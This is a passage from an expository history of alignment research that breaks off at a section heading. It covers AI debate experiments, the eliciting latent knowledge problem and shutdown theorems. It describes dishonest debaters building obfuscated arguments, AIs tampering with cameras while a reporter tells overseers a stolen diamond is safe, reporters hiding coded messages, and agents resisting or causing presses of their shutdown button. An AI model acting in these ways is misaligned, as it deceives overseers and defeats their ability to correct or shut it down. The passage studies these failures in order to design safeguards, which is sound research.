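To study this, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates in the second half of 2019 with people playing the AI systems. *Writeup* (2020) describes these debates. One debater argued honestly for the right answer to a tricky physics question, and the other argued for a wrong one. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The judges knew less physics than the debaters. The team wanted the judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team set a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage.

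In the first debates, debaters could write whatever they liked, and even very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides made a few short claims at the same time and then objected to each other's claims. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrow dispute.

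Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases" and water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make water spill. If the term also includes the air, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

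The team's answer was cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. The opponent can then attack whichever step is false under that meaning, or show the judge the contradiction if the copy's answers are inconsistent. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, or going back and replaying the debate after an unexpected answer.

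Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), listed the problems and the rules added in response:

| Earlier arrangement | What went wrong | Rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form debate | Debaters dodged questions | Rounds that narrow down to one disputed claim |
| The opponent must dispute one of the claims | Claims that are all true can give a false impression | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
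| The judge decides whether a claim is true | "True" can itself be unclear | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| Statements stand as written | Debaters changed what they meant | Cross-examination |
| A random draw decides who picks the next dispute | A debater can keep returning to the same question | Picking a dispute costs part of a debater's score |
| Debaters try to win as often as possible | Overconfidence can pay | Scores reward accurate probabilities |
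| Debaters give each claim a separate probability | The truth of one claim may depend on another | Probabilities take earlier claims as given |

Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The overconfident answer looks better 98 times out of 100, when the event happens. The new scoring rule penalises overconfidence heavily enough in the other two cases to make honesty the better strategy.

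In Lakatos's terms these are redesigns, because the team changed the game instead of narrowing its claims about the game. Screening the judges was closer to exception-barring. After online workers had judged poorly, the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Cross-examination also created a new problem, because it encourages a debater to give answers that its opponent can't predict but its own copies will repeat. Barnes and colleagues thought a game with these incentives had no stable solution.

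### An error that nobody can find

Barnes ran into the most serious problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise a perpetual-motion machine would be possible. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say where.

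The team's rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point out a flaw. LessWrong's *Debate (AI safety technique)* records that Barnes advertised in August 2020 for people to try to defeat the protocol. Four helpers took part in many debates, and paid contractors joined the experiments. By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often construct an obfuscated argument, and that they had no remedy.

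They gave a recipe for doing this in formal logic. Suppose both debaters know that a statement F is false. The dishonest one picks another statement, A, that both consider as likely to be true as not, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true under the usual rules of logic. Exactly one claim is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can defend each claim in the same way, making four claims, then eight, with only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

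In physics debates, the dishonest debater chose subclaims that sounded like something an honest person would say. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying. They hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors.

### Primality and factoring

They also illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly prove that such a number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

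Showing that a number isn't prime is different from finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains obfuscation using Miller–Rabin, a more reliable test of this kind.

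Suppose a dishonest debater says that 91 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 9.5, so the debater claims that 91 has no factors from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The honest debater tries 7 and wins. With RSA-2048, both debaters can run a primality test and learn that one of the two ranges must contain a factor, but neither knows which. If the honest debater could always challenge the right range, repeated halving would reveal the factor, so reliably winning the debate is as hard as factoring the number.

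The honest debater offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can claim that this proof also contains an error, while admitting to not knowing where it is. In each case the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other rejects without being able to identify a mistake. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and almost every step in the dishonest one will be too.

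Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in the proof would be easy to find, whereas factors are hard to find. A failure to find an error would then support the proof but not the claim about factors. They knew of no such explanation in the physics debates. An expert might sense from having solved many similar problems that an argument took the wrong approach, but couldn't easily justify this to a judge. Honest arguments were also long, and two that they had only partly written out already contained more than 20 claims each.

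### What remained of the case for debate

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify any claim supported by an argument whose steps people could each understand, however long the argument was. This assumed that a debater who knew an argument was wrong could lead the judge to the error. Obfuscated arguments refute that assumption for debaters with limited computing power. In Lakatos's terms, they are a local counterexample to the case for debate, and they do not refute the PSPACE theorem.

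Debate could still work for an argument short enough to write out in full, or for one so robust that its conclusion would be false only if it contained many errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives an example in which an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, the debaters need to write out only 2,000 steps, but if nobody knows, they may need to write out all million. Later protocols are meant to avoid this extra work by requiring arguments to be robust.

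Amplification has the same weakness. A person may break a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and an observer can't always distinguish such a breakdown from a sound one without checking every part. Irving and Christiano had already thought amplification and debate would probably succeed or fail together.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates and take this as a sign that AI systems may tend towards it. The experiments are weaker evidence than this implies, because the team assigned people to defend wrong answers and looked for tactics that worked. They show that a capable debater can use obfuscation, but not how often training would produce it.

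Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might be beyond real debaters. The experiments showed that people could deliberately create situations where perfect play was out of reach, in ordinary language and on question after question. Christiano later said that the problem should have been obvious in advance, but that too many parts of the schemes might have been broken for each to get enough attention.

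## The worst-case method and eliciting latent knowledge, 2021–2022

By 2021 Christiano had returned to theory after several years of mostly applied work. He described alternating between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it could fail. An algorithm failed if it could produce an AI that strategically deceived people and resisted correction, or if using it would cause developers to lose out to competitors who didn't. He planned to continue until he had a precise algorithm and couldn't think of any such story about it, then build it and see how it worked in practice.

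He thought this demanding standard might make research easier. It is often quicker to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will usually behave, and researchers can use very simple cases because the algorithm has to handle those too. He gave a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that met the standard. If every idea failed, he would look for what the failures had in common and try to explain why the problem was unsolvable. He also thought there was a roughly even chance that theory would produce no big insights, so he wanted experiments to continue in parallel.

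A failure story can be wrong. In one of Christiano's, an AI predicted what its cameras would show by simulating atoms. People who adopted the AI's model could predict the video too, but they couldn't tell from it which atoms made up a person. Christiano then noticed that this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the story ended in the same failure when revised so that the AI reasoned more roughly about some things and still used concepts that people didn't share. Christiano had to argue about whether his counterexamples could exist, whereas geometers could settle whether the picture frame was a counterexample to Euler's formula by counting.

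### A search guided by counterexamples

Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a newsletter, recognised the method as a counterexample-guided search, a standard technique in computer science. Such a search looks for one proposal that works in every case:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

Here x is an alignment proposal, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. The search has three steps:

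1. Choose any x, and start an empty list of counterexamples, Y.
2. Look for a y in which x fails. If there isn't one, stop. Otherwise, add it to Y.
3. Find a new x that works for everything in Y, then go back to step 2.

Program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to fit a specification, uses the same loop. Suppose the program has to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The search might run like this:

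| Candidate program | Counterexample (a, b) | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Return b | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Always return 2 | (3, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Return a if a > b, otherwise return b | None | | |

The loop saves work because no step involves every program and every input together. Step 2 involves a single program, and step 3 involves a short list of inputs. Step 2 has to follow each repair because a program can pass every counterexample on the list and still be wrong. "Always return 2" handles both counterexamples only because the right answer happened to be 2 each time.

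A computer can prove that no pair of numbers defeats the last program, but Christiano could only say that he hadn't thought of a failure. One reader objected that quick progress on individual failure stories might be misleading, since a claim about all plausible stories seems to require understanding how the system behaves. Christiano replied that researchers were a long way from having an algorithm whose failures were hard to imagine, and that once they had one, they could switch to arguing that no failure story was possible.

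### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center, applied this method to an AI that guards a diamond. The AI controls a vault full of equipment too complicated for the vault's owner to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

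The search might find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a screen in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. But to predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses but its output doesn't reveal. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI could find ways around them.

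They instead proposed adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The problem is how to train the reporter to answer honestly.

They presented their work as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works inside.
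3. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's case is implausible.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it has the information to know this. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake gives the breaker a valid counterexample, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. In Lakatos's terms this is exception-barring, but Christiano and colleagues announced the restriction before the game began, which prevents the kind of dispute that Delta caused by redefining "polyhedron"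 after each counterexample.

### Strategies that improve the training data

The simplest strategy is to train the reporter on situations that people fully understand and hope it stays honest in harder ones. The breaker responds by describing two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that answer.

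| Situation | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Hidden theft | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations are in the training data, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the people labelling the data sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes.

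To make the case precise, the breaker assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked variables that shows how the probability of each depends on others. The person's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports which of the person's location categories that point falls in. The simulator gives the person's net only the video and the actions, and uses that net to infer the rest.

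Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that real models are messier. But they argued that a predictor could plausibly reason this way about some things, and that a training strategy shouldn't fail just because it did.

The builder's next strategy is to have somebody operate the vault and try to fool the observers. The operator knows what really happened and can label the data correctly. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will now give wrong answers in training.

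The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter matches every label, but it fails if the AI exploits a weakness that depends on physics nobody understands.

The builder keeps the operator and adds AI assistants that help people learn the missing physics. The assistants could come from debate or amplification, which Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, would work. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to improve its predictions. The breaker replies that it may find useful patterns with much less computation than any process that produces explanations. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that can also explain why. When the available computation ran out, people would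 still be missing some of what the predictor had learned, and the reporter could simulate those better-informed but still fallible people.

The builder then tries to remove the gap by having people adopt the best model that gradient descent can find, a proposal called imitative generalisation. Gradient descent searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would most improve people's predictions of the video. But the best net might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the video and still not know how to label a theft. Christiano and colleagues called the task of matching such a model to human concepts ontology identification, and most of the report deals with it.

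### Strategies that penalise the wrong reporter

Since better data might never separate the two reporters, the builder starts to look at how they work inside. The training now minimises

error on training questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters have zero error, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

The builder first penalises complexity. A simulator needs a description of the whole human model, while a translator only needs a description of where the relevant concepts are in the predictor. If the human model takes 1,000 lines to describe and the translation takes 300, the penalty favours the translator. The breaker then makes the predictor larger. Its concepts may be so remote from human ones that translation takes 5,000 lines while the human model still takes 1,000, in which case the penalty favours the simulator.

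A penalty on computing time looks more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator may be able to look up the answer, whereas the simulator has to carry out inference in the human model. But this inference might be easy for every question in the training data, and finding the answer in an enormous predictor might be slow. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more room for hope than the earlier ones, because somebody might design training questions hard enough to slow the simulator down.

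The builder can also penalise reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber puts up a screen and steals the diamond, and later the screen rips on camera. A translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor computes the theft, but a simulator can't do so until the predictor computes the rip, because the rip determines what people will believe.

The breaker reverses this order. A highly competent robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet certain. A reporter under pressure to answer early can stop there and report that the diamond is safe.

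A translator works only with the predictor it was made for, but a simulator works with many because it needs only the video and the actions. The builder therefore adds another penalty, log N, where N is the number of predictors that a reporter works with. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe and a reporter works with only eight possible predictors, three more bits are enough to identify the right one, because log₂ 8 = 3. But a simulator can memorise a description of its own predictor, make a few spot checks, and give nonsense answers if anything is different. It then works with only one predictor. Memorising takes few bits if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of many atoms obeying a few simple laws would.

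The last strategy compares a reporter's answers across situations. If two robberies are almost identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, the difference is a reason to be suspicious. A simulator could respond by choosing answers that look consistent as well as convincing, but this is harder because it has to consider many situations together.

All these strategies are redesigns in Lakatos's terms. The builder never claims success only for small predictors or honest robbers, because the game doesn't allow restrictions that exclude a plausible case. Christiano's general method was less strict. If a failure story depended on something he thought he could safely rule out, he might add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violated it, which is what Lakatos called lemma incorporation.

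### Playing the game in public

Readers took the builder's role in the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work. One proposed measuring the distance between a situation in the AI's model and a situation in the human model by comparing what each model expects to observe after the same actions. A large distance would be a warning that people didn't understand the situation.

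Christiano imagined that the AI had connected the vault's camera and controls to a box that simulated what people expected. The observations would match exactly, so the distance would be zero. He said he had first seen this counterexample in an earlier paper. The commenter argued that real events might disrupt the box, which would make the AI less sure of its predictions and give it a reason to avoid tampering. Christiano replied that more ambitious goals are harder to actually achieve, while faking success stays about equally hard.

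In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for any strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that would force the breaker to invent something new, and up to $50,000 for the best ideas. The announcement listed nine features of the world that existing counterexamples relied on. One was a simulation that permanently replaced the vault's camera and controls, as in Christiano's reply. Entrants had to handle all nine together or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent. The Center also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made, and added the counterexamples to those proposals to its list.

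*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported $70,000 in awards to eight people, from 30 proposals by 25 people. When the contest ended, the Alignment Research Center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the maximum of $50,000. The Center grouped about 90% of the entries into families, including these:

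| Idea | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A simulator uses the state as a random seed to choose among worlds that fit the video |
| Penalise a reporter that could easily be adapted to predict people's beliefs | Training produces a scrambled simulator that is hard to adapt |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter hides coded messages in its answers |
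| Penalise abrupt changes between similar situations | The predictor's own representation may change abruptly |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression may itself use a simulation of human beliefs |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, then see whether the consequences make sense | One answer may depend on information spread throughout the predictor |

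The hidden-message case shows how the Center decided what counted as new. In the simplest version, the message is hidden in the wording of an answer. The Center thought this would almost always be possible, so it gave only honourable mentions to entries that this version defeated. Some entrants restricted the wording and required consistent answers. To defeat these entries, the breaker needed questions whose answers could not be determined from the rest of the data, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Center considered this an additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to those entries.

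The proposal about abrupt changes used the example of a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. If the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch, the simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed in the vault. But it is hard to define "almost nothing" for the predictor. If it stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" can reverse what it believes about the diamond, so an honest translator's answers would jump as well.

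Some ideas didn't qualify because existing counterexamples covered them. One entrant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people could recognise. Cotra replied that the argument about science and gradient descent seemed to apply, since a competitor who didn't impose this requirement might build a better predictor. The entrant asked why that argument didn't rule out every strategy, since each adds some overhead.

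The strategies change only the reporter. If training the reporter costs 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from 110% to 120% of the predictor's cost. Forcing the predictor to think in human terms, by contrast, might prevent it from learning some things at all. Christiano added that the predictor could also satisfy a vague requirement with parts that looked meaningful but did nothing useful.

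The Center said that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge, and that most explored approaches it had also considered. The contest therefore did more to teach people the method, which was one of its stated purposes, than to find new strategies. The convergence could mean that the Center had searched thoroughly, but it could also have arisen because every entrant started from the same report, with its list of strategies and counterexamples.

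### How plausible must a failure be?

Christiano treated a story about how an algorithm could fail as plausible until somebody showed that it wasn't. Shah liked the general approach but didn't think he could apply it himself, because he couldn't tell what made a story acceptable. Shah offered one that seemed to defeat every algorithm, in which the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano answered that a story has to explain why the rule leads to disaster in that circumstance. He would keep asking for details until he found a contradiction, or until he had asked enough times to accept that there probably wasn't one. He agreed that this required judgment.

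Another reader distinguished several standards for accepting a scheme. A developer could accept one after hearing how it was supposed to work, or only after failing to think of any likely way for it to go wrong. Christiano required that there be no plausible failure, and a stricter researcher might require that there be no physically possible one. Christiano didn't think it mattered exactly where to draw the line between the last two. He expected the best remaining failure story to become less plausible as the algorithms improved.

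Critics also asked why a worst-case solution should exist. Christiano had called an AI that turns against its makers an extreme and somewhat strange failure. One commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, but the bridges people build rarely do. Another replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and that nobody could yet do the equivalent for AI. Christiano compared the problem to insecure software, where a disaster usually results from an avoidable mistake. He accepted that the comparison mattered, since he would see no reason to think anyone could build a bridge that stands in all conditions.

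A related worry was that a solution might handle toy examples and then fail on real systems. Christiano granted this, but thought a method that failed on simple reasoning was unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning, so the simple cases were worth solving first.

Abram Demski, who won a prize for proposing to change facts in the predictor, faced the objection that assuming speculative dangers will occur rules out good solutions. Suppose one scheme fails in a scenario with a 1% chance and another fails in a scenario with a 60% chance. The breaker defeats both, so the worst-case game treats them as equal, although anyone who had to use one would want the first.

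Demski proposed a probabilistic version of the exercise, in which the breaker's scenarios have weights and the builder can make progress by reducing the total risk. Small risks still matter, because five independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. The weights are hard to choose. Christiano and colleagues worried about methods that work on human-level AI and then fail soon afterwards with little warning, and there is little past experience to use in estimating how likely that is.

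Christiano had cited the history of cryptography as a precedent for his method, since early cryptographers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into precise definitions. Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography, asked why the comparison hadn't made Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had Dai.

Christiano said he might change his mind if he saw careful analyses that had failed in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, theorists could easily describe attacks that a security proof didn't cover, and systems stayed vulnerable because their makers had other priorities. He suggested comparing a published proof about SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, with the software people actually used. He also doubted that alignment was like cryptography, because cryptographers assume that attackers exist, while alignment researchers are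 trying not to create one.

Their disagreement is partly about history. A long, unsuccessful search for failure stories is good evidence of safety if theorists had already described most of the serious breaks. If experts often missed them, such a search is much weaker evidence, even when skilled experts conduct it.

Adam Shimi argued that researchers should aim for productive mistakes rather than perfect answers. On this view, a failed proposal can be worth making if it teaches researchers something about the problem. The vault strategies are a good example. After several attempts to improve the data failed, the Center advised contestants that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough and that they would need to penalise something about how the reporter worked internally.

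### From the vault to estimating what networks do

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or understanding clearly why it was hard. A reviewer later wrote in the comments on the Center's announcement that the problem was still open. Researchers continue to use the problem's terms. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under various standards of oversight, and cites the direct translator and human simulator to explain why a model's answers may differ from what it has learned. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model built to withhold what it knows about vulnerabilities in code, so that researchers can test methods for extracting that knowledge.

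The Center took a more mathematical direction. GreaterWrong's index of posts on *eliciting latent knowledge* includes a November 2022 post by Christiano on mechanistic anomaly detection. This approach checks whether a prediction has its usual cause. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it predicts the same picture because of a screen, a different part of its calculation produces the prediction. A detector could flag that difference without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

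One reader pointed out that this approach suits guarding a vault, where the owner wants things to stay the same, better than searching for a new cancer cure, which would have to work for a reason that had never applied before. The reply was that people could still ask whether the patient looked healthy on camera for the usual reason, namely that the patient was healthy.

To recognise an unusual cause, researchers need to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Complete proofs about large networks are rarely practical, so the Alignment Research Center studied the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. This presumption treats two events as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. If each of two neurons is active on 10% of inputs, the starting estimate is that both are active on 0.1 × 0.1 =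 1% of inputs. If somebody then discovers that both neurons respond to the same signal, the estimate rises. The open problem was to make this revisable reasoning precise.

By 2026 the Center was working on estimating a network's average output from its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. For a single neuron that outputs max(0, x), where x follows a standard normal distribution, the exact average is

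1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

A hundred samples would typically miss this by about 0.06, and reducing the error to 0.006 would take 10,000 samples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some method of calculating from the weights does at least as well as sampling. The Center has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network.

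Rare events show the connection with the vault most clearly. Suppose a network outputs 1 when a plan involves tampering and 0 otherwise, and one plan in a million involves tampering. Ten thousand random samples would include no tampering 99% of the time, but a calculation from the weights might detect it. However, the Center's algorithm meets its accuracy target on average over networks with random weights. A trained predictor's weights are far from random, and the breaker in the original game could choose the worst predictor instead of an average one.

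## Shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences, 2023–2026

Soares and colleagues had proved that simple rewards for shutting down give an agent a reason to tamper with its shutdown button, but their theorems covered only agents that maximise expected utility. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proved similar results for a wider class of agents, then used these results to look for a design that they would not cover. The work began as an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest. The first half became *The shutdown problem*, and Thornley developed his own proposal in later papers.

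### Six assumptions

In Thornley's setting, the agent can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose it thinks the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Tampering costs nothing and changes only these chances. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
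2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and uses predictions of its next choice to judge its present options.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to tamper with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
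6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers running on to shutting down will always try to prevent a press of the shutdown button, and an agent with the opposite preference will always try to cause one. The proof treats each action as a lottery between running on and shutting down. Since the agent doesn't mind having tampered, the lotteries differ only in the probability of each outcome. An agent that prefers running on therefore tries to prevent a press, which has a 90% chance of working. The proof doesn't depend on how strong the preference is, so the result also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility.

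Thornley's theorem predicts behaviour that designers don't want, so they need an exception, a useful agent that violates one of the theorem's assumptions and does not interfere with its shutdown button. Counterexamples to Euler's formula, by contrast, were a problem for anyone who wanted to keep the formula.

Most of the assumptions are hard to give up. An agent that didn't think one step ahead would be of little use, and a sensible agent facing uncertainty prefers better chances of getting what it wants. Thornley thought useful agents with intransitive preferences might be possible, but couldn't see how intransitivity would stop them tampering. Armstrong's utility indifference makes an agent's preferences depend on the options it has, and Soares and colleagues had already found faults in that proposal.

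Training the agent to dislike tampering looks more promising, but what counts as tampering depends partly on what people want. Manipulating the user to avoid shutdown counts, for example, but satisfying the user so that they leave the agent running doesn't. Thornley doubted that trainers could be confident they had taught such a complicated aversion strongly and generally enough to rely on it.

### Why complete preferences cause trouble

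The theorem does not cover an agent with no preference about the button, so designers could try to build one. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is difficult if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects, it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values them equally, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can find from 0 to 5 of them in a short run or a long one, and among runs of the same length it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. Each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, because the agent ranks the long runs one above another. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In every other pair it prefers one run, which gives it a reason to tamper with its shutdown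 button.

A third theorem drops the assumption that tampering is free. Suppose the agent would find 5 facts today and 4 tomorrow, written (5, 4). It is patient enough to give up one fact today for three more tomorrow, so it prefers (4, 7) to (5, 4). For the same reason, it prefers (5, 4) to (6, 1). Now compare (5, 4) with (5, shutdown), in which somebody presses the button before tomorrow's work:

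- If the agent prefers (5, 4), it also prefers (4, 7) to (5, shutdown). It would give up a fact today to prevent the press.
- If it prefers (5, shutdown), it also prefers that to (6, 1). It would give up a fact today to cause the press.
- If it values the two exactly equally, both conclusions follow.

Completeness requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Without it, the agent might have no preference between (5, 4) and (5, shutdown), and still have none after one of them was improved. The first step of the argument would then fail. Thornley chose to give up completeness, which is not among the six assumptions of the first theorem.

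People often have incomplete preferences of this kind. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. A single utility scale can't represent this. If pistachio and plain mint both score 10 and the chips add 1, mint with chips scores 11 and must be preferred to pistachio.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

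Thornley described the challenge as finding preferences that developers could train and that would keep agents both useful and easy to shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete sequence of situations and actions up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either one is.

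Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. He presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make an agent do what people want and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims depend on complicated human preferences, whereas POST depends only on how long trajectories last, which is easy to observe.

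Choosing at random could be dangerous if the agent then resisted shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that agents in the real world will rarely, if ever, choose between trajectories whose lengths they know. A competent agent always assigns some probability to each possible length, because shutdown might come early or late whether or not it resists. It is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) allows it to prefer one to the other.

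Thornley returns to the ice-cream shop to work out which lottery the agent will choose. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias a spinning wheel that picks one. Thornley expects competent agents to follow the same rule, and shows that together with POST it implies neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different trajectory lengths. The philosopher Sami Petersen derives neutrality differently, by grouping trajectories that the agent can compare and assuming that the agent favours a lottery that does better within each group.

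Suppose a badly trained agent cares only about making paperclips, and can resist shutdown at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Chance that it comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows shutdown even though its goal is wrong, because it compares the options one length at a time, and 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

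This guarantee depends on a condition Thornley calls Resisting Shutdown is Costly. For every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that is better for some length of run and at least as good for every other. In Lakatos's terms, adding this condition is lemma incorporation. In an old counterexample, programmers press the button with a robotic arm, and the agent can make two extra paperclips from the arm's metal however long it runs. A neutral agent will dismantle the arm. This is a global counterexample to the claim that neutral agents never disable their buttons, but not to Thornley's conditional version.

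Another group of researchers arrived at incomplete preferences through the off-switch game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a person who tells a robot their preferences over pairs, each with a shutdown instruction and an outcome. The robot could change the instruction to block or cause its own shutdown. To prevent this, the model requires preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

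### A reward for varying the length

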